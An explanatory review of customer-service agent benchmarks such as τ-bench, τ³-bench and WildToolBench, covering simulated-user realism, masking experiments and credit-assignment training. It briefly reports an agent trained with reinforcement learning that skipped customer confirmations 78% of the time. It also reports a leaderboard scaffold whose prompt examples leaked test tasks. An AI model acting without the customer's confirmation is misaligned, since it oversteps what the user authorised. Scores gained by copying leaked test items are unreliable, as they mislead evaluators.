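In one task, a customer called John Smith has a phone that shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, the test software turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The simulated customer is told the symptom but not the causes. The agent can look up his account but can't access the phone, while he has 30 functions for reading and changing the phone's state.

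In an example conversation from Barres and colleagues, the agent asks for the simulated user's phone number, finds the account and asks the user to check airplane mode. The user runs a function that reports the phone's network status and replies that airplane mode is on. The agent tells him to turn it off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognize it, and tells him to take it out and put it back. The signal returns, and the agent passes the test because a final check finds the phone connected.

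Here the missing details are in the state of a device, which the agent can't look up, so it has to know what to ask the user to check. The simulated user acts only when asked and refuses to perform several actions at once, so the agent must also ask for one thing at a time.

The designers generated the tasks from building blocks, each with functions that create a fault, fix it and check the result. They sorted the blocks into 15 groups and combined at most one block from each, which gave 2,285 possible tasks. The benchmark uses 114 of these, with two to nine faults each. The designers could check automatically that each task was solvable and that it stayed unsolved until every fix was in place.

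### What the telecom test isolates

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from working through another person, Barres and colleagues ran the same faults in three ways:

- In the default setting, the agent guides the user.
- In the no-user setting, the agent receives a written summary of the problem and controls the phone itself.
- In the "oracle plan" setting, the agent still guides the user but receives the correct sequence of actions in advance.

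GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of tasks in the default setting and o4-mini on 42%. Without a user, their scores rose by 18 and 25 points, to about 52% and 67%. Both models also did better when they were given the correct plan, and o4-mini benefited more.

This is close to a paired test, but removing the user changes several things at once. The agent gets a clear summary of the problem and what would count as a solution, so it doesn't have to get this from the customer. It also reads the phone's status directly instead of relying on the customer's description.

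The simulated user's own mistakes can explain only part of the drop. Two reviewers read each of 200 conversations between a GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-4.1 user:

| Domain | Conversations reviewed | With a user error | With a user error that prevented success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Store | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If all of those serious telecom errors turned successes into failures, they would account for 6 of the 18 points GPT-4.1 lost. The sample contained only three such errors, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower.

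Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools. The simulated user doesn't have to imagine what the phone's screen shows, because a function returns it. The simulated users in the store and airline tasks rely on long written instructions with many conditions, which a language model can misread.

The two agents failed a third to a half of the tasks even when they controlled everything, so conversation was not the only obstacle. In the default setting, their success rate fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. On these long tasks, the advantage of working alone shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20.

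Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less reliable on telecom tasks than on airline tasks. Its pass^1 was about the same on both, at 49% on telecom, but its score fell faster on telecom as the number of required successes increased.

Barres and colleagues also varied how comfortable the customer was with technology. One persona was a 41-year-old office administrator who knew the usual phone settings, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who found technical terms confusing. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Surprisingly, they did no better with a user who had no persona than with the librarian. These personas differ mostly in technical skill. A later benchmark, RUT-Bench, varies how emotional and cooperative the user is.

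Using a second model to simulate the user adds to the cost. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, each task cost about 8.6 cents for the agent and 5.9 cents for the user. One run through all three domains cost about $40.

### τ³-bench: corrected tasks, company documents and voice

Sierra published the third version, τ³-bench, on March 18, 2026. It adds two new kinds of test and corrects many of the old tasks.

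The corrections matter for anyone reading older scores. Princeton's reliability page says that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong reference answers, contradictions with the policy or ambiguous descriptions. Princeton offers the other 26 as a separate set for cleaner comparisons. The most accurate agent on its page completed 58.8% of all 50 tasks. The 26 sound tasks make up only 52%, so that agent must have passed some of the faulty ones, and a bad agent may pass some too.

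Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the benchmark's code repository, reports more than 75 task fixes in the new version. The fixes replace wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, remove constraints that no agent could satisfy and tell the simulated user what to do when its first choice is unavailable. For example, a customer who wants a particular kind of seat needs a second choice in case the plane has none left. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, many of the revisions came from an audit by Amazon and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic.

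A comparison from before the 2026 corrections suggests that the edition of a test can affect scores substantially. GPT-4.1 scored at best 36% on the airline tasks on Princeton's leaderboard, and 56% on the edition that Barres and colleagues had revised for τ²-bench. The revised tasks may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests also used different software and Princeton ran the model only once. Scores from different editions should not be ranked together.

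In the first new domain, a bank, the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. Some of its tools appear only in those documents. To resolve a disputed payment, it might have to find the right policy, freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order.

At release, the best model was GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, for which Sierra reports a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. If every task had been equally difficult, that pass^1 would have given a pass^4 of only 0.4%. The model could evidently do a small group of tasks almost every time and most others rarely or never.

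When Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best success rate rose to about 40%, so most of the remaining failures must have come from applying the rules, carrying out the steps or dealing with the customer rather than from searching. Barres reports in *news*, a page of announcements, that the best ordinary score had reached 37.4% by May 2026.

The second addition tests agents by voice. It uses the existing store, airline and telecom tasks, but the customer may have an accent, call from a noisy café, interrupt, or say "uh-huh" while the agent is talking. The agent may mishear the customer, even though the customer leaves no more unsaid than before. One misheard letter in an email address can stop the agent from identifying the customer, which makes the rest of the task impossible.

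Sierra compared voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They succeeded on 31% to 51% of tasks with clear sound and no interruptions, and on 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. A text model that did not reason before answering scored about 54%, and text models that did reason reached about 85%. The tasks are the same throughout, so the difference between clear and realistic calls measures fairly directly how much noise and interruptions lower the success rate. The difference between voice and text also reflects differences between the models.

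Sierra's later post *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30%, for an OpenAI model released in August 2025, to 67%, for an xAI model released in April 2026.

### Test examples in an agent's prompt

Even a well-written task is useless if the agent has already seen the answer. On December 8, 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. The agent used "few-shot" prompting, meaning its prompt included worked examples to imitate, and the file of examples turned out to contain tasks from the test.

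The fault was in what Princeton calls a scaffold, the software around the model. Any model run with this scaffold could have benefited, even if its developer had done nothing wrong. It could have scored high by copying a demonstration instead of working out what the customer wanted.

Princeton kept the results from a different scaffold that contained no such examples. On that scaffold, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share the top score of 56%. Princeton has stopped adding new models, so this ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

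### What scores near 100% mean

The telecom test was the hardest of the three domains for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but by May 2026 leading models had almost solved it. The *Tau2 Telecom* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 at 99.3%, and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. That gap is less than half a task out of 114, which is too small to rank the models.

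These scores show progress. An agent can't reach 99% by guessing, because the phone has to work at the end and a task may have up to nine faults. Today's best models can diagnose these faults and guide a simulated customer through the repairs, so the 18- to 25-point loss that Barres and colleagues measured can't be a permanent limit on agents that work through a user.

High scores on some tasks don't show that the same agents can handle harder rules. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 scored 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline and 69.9% on store tasks, but only 38.1% on banking, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, which quotes the developer's own figures from October 2026. The telecom policy gives step-by-step procedures for a limited set of faults, while in banking the agent has to find out which procedure applies.

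The telecom tasks are also easier to prepare for because their 2,285 combinations come from only 15 groups of faults, and the code and data are public. A developer could train a model on similar conversations without copying any test task. Other researchers had already generated training data for the original τ-bench before the second version came out. Such training may well teach useful skills, but a high score is then weaker evidence of how the model would cope with an unfamiliar company.

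An agent with a high average score can also be unreliable. Sierra says that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the store, airline and telecom tasks. If an agent's pass^1 is exactly 80%, its pass^4 could be anywhere from 41% to 80%. It is 41% if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and 80% if it always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. A business would want to know which, because in the second case it could send the kinds of requests that always fail to a person.

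A score also depends on the model that plays the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and in their check, 6% of telecom conversations contained a customer error that made success impossible. A score of 99.3% is possible only if such errors affect less than 1% of conversations. Either their small sample had unusually many errors or the simulated customers behind the newer scores make fewer. LLM Stats does not name the model that played the customer, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the agents. Steel, another site that collects scores, lists an overall 63.2% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5 with GPT-5.2 as the customer.

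Finally, the simulated telecom customer is unusually helpful. It does what the agent asks, reports what the phone shows and doesn't give up after several failed suggestions. Real customers may skip a step or say they have restarted the phone when they haven't. Researchers have since replaced the simulated customer with people on τ-bench and masked some of the replies on τ²-bench to see how much the simulated user affects the results.

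## Whether simulated users stand in for people: two experiments

τ-bench gives its simulated customer written instructions, and a person can follow the same instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, therefore put people in the customer's place in all 165 of the original store and airline tasks. ("Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the real world.)

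The participants were 451 adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They lived in the United States, were 18 to 80 years old, and mostly spoke English as their main language. Three separate groups worked through the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and each participant rated it in a survey afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

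The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations for poor role-playing and careless survey answers, and kept only those that passed. Some screening is necessary with paid participants, but this step may also have removed confused or impatient people who resemble real customers.

### How closely the simulations matched

The study compares people and simulated users in six ways. Four of them concern the user's messages:

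- Communication style covers length, politeness and variation.
- Information pattern covers how many details the user gives, and how early.
- Clarification covers questions, doubts and pushback.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

The other two are the agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty and the survey ratings.

The agreement scores in the table compare the average rate of each message feature for people and for GPT-4o in the customer's role. Each score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, multiplied by 100, so equal rates score 100.

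| Share of user messages with | People | GPT-4o | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| A polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| An expression of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

A program counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the scores are approximate. The error-reaction score, for instance, counts words such as "instead" in any message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

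The overall index is the average of the six comparisons. The table shows the best and worst of the 31 simulators, two others, and how well the groups of participants matched one another. A lower number in the last column means the agent's success rate was closer to its rate with people.

| Customer played by | Overall index | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
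| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 points |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 19.2 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but it predicted the agent's success rate with people about as well as another group of people would have. So the overall index is a poor guide to which simulator a benchmark should use.

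Newer models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The lowest scorer, HumanLM-opinion, is one of four models in the study trained specifically to behave like people.

### Two ways to give a name and zip code

In one store task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for his name, zip code and, if he has it, the order number. The human participant playing Johnson typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number.

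The participant's reply led to an authentication error, and the agent had to ask again. That conversation took eight turns, while the one with GPT-4o as the user took three. Both replies contain the same name and zip code, so the error must have come from the participant's terse wording or from chance. Zhou and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often short replies cause errors.

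### An "easy mode" for agents

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customers volunteer details, tolerate mistakes and rarely lose patience. The four specially trained simulators gave success rates below 63.6%, which the researchers attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

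But people playing customers can fail in ways that real customers can't. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 18 τ-bench store tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main source of failure in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones.

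A participant might misread the instructions or accept a different lamp from the one described. If a real customer were happy with a different lamp, the agent would have succeeded, but τ-bench counts the task as failed because the database doesn't match the reference answer. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, participants considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful. Some were probably right, but others may not have known that the agent had, say, refunded the wrong card. The 63.6% figure could therefore underestimate how well GPT-5.2 would serve real customers, and part of the gap between people and simulators may come from role-playing.

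### Results that point the other way

Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller overall difference. Their agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50% with simulated users on the same tasks. Simulated users could also make hard tasks look too hard. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. But on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

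Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the experiment used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to set their simulated scores. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it will still fail all five runs about 17% of the time, and the task will look impossible. Fresh simulated runs on the selected tasks would have given a fairer comparison.

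The two studies agree that simulated users are too polite, but disagree on whether they write too much. Seshadri and colleagues counted 13.4 words per message for simulated users and about 12.5 for Americans. They instructed everyone to begin by giving an email address, which may have made the conversations more alike.

The agent's success rate also differed widely among people. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A single simulated customer can't match both groups, and a benchmark that reports one average would hide the difference.

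Results from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) cast doubt on part of the "easy mode" explanation. The study kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the user in 375 tasks from the newer τ-bench domains. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, so changing the simulator can shift an agent's score by more than many of the gaps between agents on a leaderboard.

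The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. When they did this, the agent's success rate was only 4 points lower on average, and for some models and domains it was higher. When users strayed from their goal, for example by stopping too early, the success rate fell by about 52 points, so a simulated user that strays can make an agent look worse than it is.

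Users who give details early change what the test measures. In successful conversations with these users, agents made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. In one telecom task, the customer opened with his name and phone number, so the conversation didn't test whether the agent would ask for them. This is a serious flaw in a benchmark of hidden intent, even if the success rate stays the same.

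### Rankings and better simulators

A simulator that raises every agent's success rate by ten points would still rank the agents correctly. Studies of rankings are somewhat more favorable to simulators, although they use other kinds of tasks. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle people's emotions, found rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between human judgments and two simulators. Each simulator favored the model it was built on. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for making charts, reports a correlation of 0.86 between human ratings and results with its simulated user.

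Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps and games with an AI agent. The best simulator's ranking of nine agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with a ranking based on real users' reactions, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. A leaderboard using this simulator could separate strong agents from weak ones but might well misorder agents of similar strength.

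They also tested whether measures of realism can detect faulty simulators by planting ten faults, such as changing the simulated user's goal or making it approve broken work. The behavioral index from the τ-bench study of 451 people detected none of them. It compares average behavior, so it can miss a simulated user that sounds normal but has the wrong goal. Their own set of measures detected all ten, though they had designed both the measures and the faults.

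Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not work. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

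Training simulators on real conversations looks more promising. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, a small model that produces 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations still led by 28.2% on naturalness. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with people on coding and writing tasks and found that combining simulators with different habits came closer to real users' mix of behavior. In ordinary chatbot conversations, too, simulated users cause less friction than people do, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026).

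### Removing sentences from the user's replies

People differ from simulated users in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference lowers an agent's success rate. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated one difference, the amount of information that reaches the agent.

Their software leaves the simulated user's opening message intact. It splits each later reply into sentences and replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]" at a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Suppose a later reply asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and requests a refund to the original card. The agent might receive everything except the order number. The simulated user's view of the conversation keeps the full reply and doesn't show that anything is missing.

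Masking isolates lost information better than telling the simulated user to be vague. A model given that instruction may also lose track of facts, change its goal or become less cooperative, much as GPT-5-mini expressed more doubts when instructed to behave more like a human. Using a weaker model as the user has the same problem. Masking leaves the simulated user's facts, goal and instructions unchanged, and the researchers know exactly what the agent missed. They can therefore run a paired test, comparing the same task with and without the missing information.

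Masked users are not realistic, however, because the agent can see from the "[inaudible]" marker that something is missing. A real person who forgets to mention a detail leaves no such sign.

The agents were small Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion (2B) or 4 billion (4B) parameters. Bao and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They then tested them on the store tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table gives the 4B model's success rates.

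| Benchmark | Training | No masking | 20% masking | 40% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench store | None | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| τ²-bench store | Clear users | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| τ²-bench store | Users with 40% masking | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| ToolWOZ | None | 77.3% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| ToolWOZ | Clear users | 85.5% | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| ToolWOZ | Users with 40% masking | 85.9% | 80.5% | 74.8% |

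The model trained with clear users lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ. The test sets are small. The τ²-bench set had 34 tasks with three runs each, so the drop was from 55 successes to 42. But every agent in the table did worse with masked users, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Training the agent with masked users, who say less, did not help. With 40% masking, the model trained on masked users scored 2 points lower on τ²-bench than the one trained on clear users, and almost the same on ToolWOZ. Mixing clear and masked users, or increasing the masking gradually, gave no improvement larger than the normal variation between runs.

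Training with clear users also made the 4B model more likely to act without confirmation. When masking removed a customer's "yes", the model asked again 74% of the time before training, but went ahead without the confirmation 78% of the time after it. The reward depends on the final database, so it does not penalize skipping the confirmation when the change is correct.

### Asking more often and asking for the right thing

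Bao and colleagues told the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat it before calling a function. On ToolWOZ, the agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. With 40% masking, the untrained model's success rose by 1.9 points and the success of the model trained with clear users fell by 1.2 points, but both changes are within the noise.

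To test what would help, the experiment used 150 ToolWOZ dialogues, each stopped at a point where masking seemed to have removed a detail the task needed. Each dialogue was then continued from that point in several ways, with four runs of each. Because all continuations of a dialogue share the same past, any consistent difference between them must come from what happens after that point.

| Change at the point of the loss | Gain over leaving the reply masked | Share of the full gain |
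|---|---|---|
| Restore the complete reply | 11.0 points | 100% |
| Ask the user to repeat once | 4.5 points | 41% |
| Ask whenever something is masked | 1.3 points | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 points | 14% |

One question at a chosen point helped more than asking after every loss. Asking every time uses up turns, and ToolWOZ allows the agent only 16. Many of the questions are also unnecessary. In the water-bottle example, the agent may be able to find a lost order number in the customer's account. It has to ask about a lost refund instruction, because only the customer can supply that.

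The 41% figure needs correcting because a later check found that masking had not removed any required booking detail in 39 of the 150 dialogues, and that six more had partly wrong labels. In the 105 dialogues with correct labels, asking once recovered only 25% of the full gain. So when a required detail is missing, even a well-timed request to repeat leaves most of the loss unrecovered.

Evidence from τ²-bench also suggests that asking too few questions isn't the main problem. When masking removed an identifier such as an order number or email address, the agent already asked for it in 76% of cases, and it eventually got 94% of the missing identifiers. The ones it never got account for only about 1 of the 12.7 points lost.

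Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to identify which part of the task is still unresolved. When they asked the 4B models to list missing booking details, the models listed 62–65% of the details that were missing but also 53–58% of those the user had already given. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already given. These figures rely on the original labels, some of which were wrong, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that stronger agents may confuse the two much less often. Telling the small models which details were missing helped little, so identifying the missing details is not enough for them.

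### Giving credit for a useful question

Ordinary training may make it hard for an agent to learn which questions are useful. In the standard method, GRPO, the agent attempts the same task eight times. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, based on whether that attempt did better or worse than the average, so a question that uncovers the missing date gets the same credit as a pointless repeated search in the same successful dialogue.

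Bao and colleagues' own method, STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization), adds credit for individual turns. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The training software uses these notes to find turns in different attempts where the agent was in the same situation, then compares what happened next. For example, in each of these turns the agent might have found a restaurant and know the party size but not the day.

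A success is discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn, so slower successes count for less. The extra credit is this discounted result minus the group's average, divided by the spread of results across all attempts at the task. The table follows an example that Bao and colleagues constructed, in which four of the eight attempts succeed, so the spread is 0.5. The average discounted result of these three attempts is 0.54.

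| Next action | Outcome | Discounted result | Ordinary credit | Extra credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the day | Success three turns later | 0.86 | +1 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Ask for the day | Success five turns later | 0.77 | +1 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Book without the day | Failure | 0 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The agent gets extra credit for a question only if attempts that include it tend to turn out better than other attempts from the same situation. The agent's notes don't have to be accurate, as long as it writes similar notes in similar situations.

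With 40% masking in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the 4B model's success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% under GRPO to 81.5%, and the 2B model's from 72.0% to 76.8%. On τ²-bench, the 4B model gained 3.5 points and the 2B model 16.6. The trained 2B model also asked more questions on ToolWOZ than the comparison models, yet needed fewer replies from the user, as one would expect if its questions were better chosen.

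These comparisons are not entirely even, because the STAGPO models first learned to imitate 33 of their own successful dialogues and the GRPO models did not. When a 2B model had the same preparation before GRPO, STAGPO's lead shrank from 16.6 points to 1.0 on τ²-bench but grew from 4.8 points to 14.3 on ToolWOZ. Without the preparation, STAGPO scored 67.1% on ToolWOZ, below GRPO's 72.0%. The evidence for STAGPO is much stronger on ToolWOZ, but even there its lead depends on the preparation. The 4B results also come from single training runs.

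Training on incomplete replies seems to matter less than how the training assigns credit. On ToolWOZ with 40% masking, a 4B model trained with STAGPO scored 80.8% when trained only on clear users and 81.5% when trained on masked users. The gap was wider for the 2B model, which scored 72.9% and 76.8%, so masked training may still help weaker agents.

Bao and colleagues tested all these agents only with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) makes a more direct check by training a separate assistant with each simulator, then having people talk to the assistants and say which they prefer.

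## WildToolBench: mixed tasks and details left in earlier turns

Researchers who distrust simulated users can instead try to make fixed dialogues more lifelike, as Yu and colleagues from Tencent and King's College London did with WildToolBench. The users in its dialogues leave details in earlier turns, put several requests into one message, and switch between giving tasks and chatting. The best of 57 models completed 61% of the tasks but only 14.45% of the four-task dialogues. Yu and colleagues conclude that ordinary user behavior is harder for agents than artificially complicated tasks are.

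Much of the same Tencent team had built two earlier versions of the test. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the mixture of tasks. A month later, *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran the tasks both with and without a record of earlier tool calls. These papers help readers check the conclusion because they describe parts of the procedure that the WildToolBench paper leaves out.

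### From user logs to test dialogues

Yu and colleagues started from a large collection of user logs. They cite earlier research in which 80% of users followed up on a request, often changing or omitting details, and say they saw the same pattern in the logs. Language models then wrote new dialogues with log samples as examples, so the test contains no real conversations.

The logs used for C³-Bench came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. If WildToolBench used the same source, it reflects how people phrase follow-up questions to a chatbot. People may write differently to an agent that can book a flight or delete a file.

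The tool descriptions come from a public list of real web services. The team took about 1,600 functions from it, and Yu and colleagues count 618 different ones in the finished dialogues, in 8 major and 24 minor categories. In C³-Bench, a language model invented what each function returned, and WildToolBench seems to use the same recorded results. This avoids ToolBench's problem with web services that stopped working, but an agent never has to deal with a service that behaves unexpectedly.

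People intervened at every stage. For each new turn, a language model proposed several requests, and human experts picked one and rewrote it, for example as "How about Shanghai?" They also corrected the tool calls and marked which calls depended on others. Pairs of reviewers then checked samples of 20% of the data, discussed the errors and repeated the process with new samples. The share they accepted rose from 62% to 78%, 86%, 94% and finally 100%. Nine experts spent a month on the whole process.

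A figure of 100% means that the reviewers found nothing more to correct, which doesn't prove that every reference answer is right. Yu and colleagues report the same five percentages for C³-Bench, but attribute them to a different process of successive self-checks, cross-checks and a final review by a senior expert.

### Four kinds of task in every order

Each of the 256 dialogues has four tasks, and each task belongs to one of four types.

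| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The weather in Chicago this weekend | Call the forecast function |
| Several calls | Uses of the word "ubiquitous" in technology articles, and its synonyms | Call two dictionary functions at once |
| Clarification | A lookup for an IP address of which the user gives only "192.22" | Ask for the full address, then call |
| No tool | How to balance security and efficiency in software design | Answer directly |

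A clarification adds at least one turn, so the dialogues average 5.27 turns for their four tasks.

When an agent should ask for clarification depends on rules that the team set. The model that drafted the reference answers had instructions to infer country codes, dates and approximate map coordinates, but to ask the user for ID numbers and timestamps (dates and times written as single numbers). An agent that converts "9 am tomorrow" into a timestamp would be helping the user, but under these rules it should have asked. The reviewers may have removed such cases.

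The no-tool type includes questions that the available tools cannot answer. If the tools cover only the population of Denmark and the user asks about Sweden, the agent should answer from its own knowledge. The benchmark scores the agent's tool calls, not the quality of its reply, so an agent can do well on this type by making no calls. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a small model, passed 96% of the no-tool tasks but only 5% of the one-call tasks.

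A transition is a change of type between two consecutive tasks. For example, a dialogue has two transitions if its four tasks need one call, several calls, one call and one call, in that order. A four-task dialogue can have at most three.

Four types in four positions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 arrangements, which is also the number of dialogues. Yu and colleagues designed C³-Bench to include every arrangement, and WildToolBench appears to keep this design. They estimate that the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn part covers 39.7% of the possible arrangements, and that only 15.7% of its tasks depend on earlier ones.

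WildToolBench covers every arrangement of task types, so each type appears equally often in each position, which makes the types easy to compare. Its phrasing may come from real users, but this design makes the transitions between types much more regular than in any user log. Only four dialogues stay with one type throughout, while 108 change type after every task.

### Three ways to leave out a detail

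Every task after the first depends on something said earlier. Yu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this happens:

- **Partial information.** The user leaves out a detail from a previous turn. After asking about the weather in New York, for instance, the user types "How about traffic conditions?"
- **Coreference.** The user points to something instead of naming it. In an example from the benchmark's code repository, Yu and colleagues show an agent listing five anime wallpapers, after which the user asks who uploaded "the third wallpaper". The agent has to find the third item's ID number, 778899, in its own earlier answer and use it in the next call.
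- **Long-range dependency.** The detail lies further back than the previous exchange. A user who has asked about the weather in Beijing, then about flights, might ask for "hotels in the city I mentioned first".

All three involve information the agent can recover itself, so it should not ask the user for it. A common error in C³-Bench was asking the user to repeat something already in the dialogue. A real user would probably be annoyed but repeat it, whereas in the benchmark the agent fails the task.

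### Scoring calls that can run in several orders

A task that needs several calls may have more than one right order. Suppose a user wants a presentation about the year's most popular film. Function A finds the film, B looks up its details, and C creates an empty presentation. B needs the film's name from A, but C can run at any time. (Yu and colleagues use a similar example, with a fourth function that fills in the slides at the end.)

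Human experts mark the dependency between A and B. A program then lists all the legal orders:

1. It finds the functions that are ready to run. At the start, these are A and C.
2. It picks any combination of them to run in one step: A alone, C alone, or both together.
3. It marks the chosen functions as done, checks which others are now ready, and repeats until none are left.
4. It goes back and tries every choice that it did not take.

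There are five legal orders:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| A | C | B |
| C | A | B |
| A and C | B | |
| A | B and C | |

The last two are the shortest, with two steps each.

As the agent works, the program discards every order that doesn't match the agent's calls so far. If the agent starts with A alone, three orders remain. If it then calls B and C together, one remains and the task is complete. An agent that starts by calling A and B together fails immediately, because B needs A's result.

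WildToolBench also measures the optimal-path rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes in one of the shortest orders, and the progress rate, which is the share of necessary calls it gets right before it goes wrong. An agent that calls A and C together and then calls B with the wrong film has a progress rate of 2/3, but it still fails the task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show why the measures should stay separate. It had the highest progress rate of any model, 64%, but an optimal-path rate of zero because, as Yu and colleagues explain, it could not make parallel calls in their tests. It took longer than necessary, but users would still have received correct answers on 39% of these tasks, about as often as with o1 or Gemini 2.0 Thinking.

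### Results by type of task

The table gives the percentages of tasks and dialogues that five of the models completed. ToolACE2-8B is a small model trained specifically to call tools.

| Model | One call | Several calls | Clarification | No tool | All tasks | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 94.9 | 61.0 | 14.5 |
| o1 | 54.3 | 39.1 | 48.0 | 93.8 | 58.8 | 12.1 |
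| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 78.1 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| ToolACE2-8B | 62.1 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 5.9 |

Gemini 2.0 Thinking led overall because it was good at recognizing when not to call a tool. It also scored highest of all 57 models on clarification tasks, though it still failed nearly half of them. On one-call tasks, it scored below GPT-4o and ToolACE2-8B.

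Tasks with several calls were the hardest type for most of the leading models, and GPT-4.1 had the best score on them, 44%. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 54% of the tasks whose calls could all run in parallel, but only 17% of those that mixed parallel and dependent calls. Some of this gap arises because a mixed task needs at least three correct calls, which gives a model more chances to fail. The scores for purely sequential tasks are all multiples of 6.25%, which implies that there are only 16 such tasks, too few for the scores to mean much.

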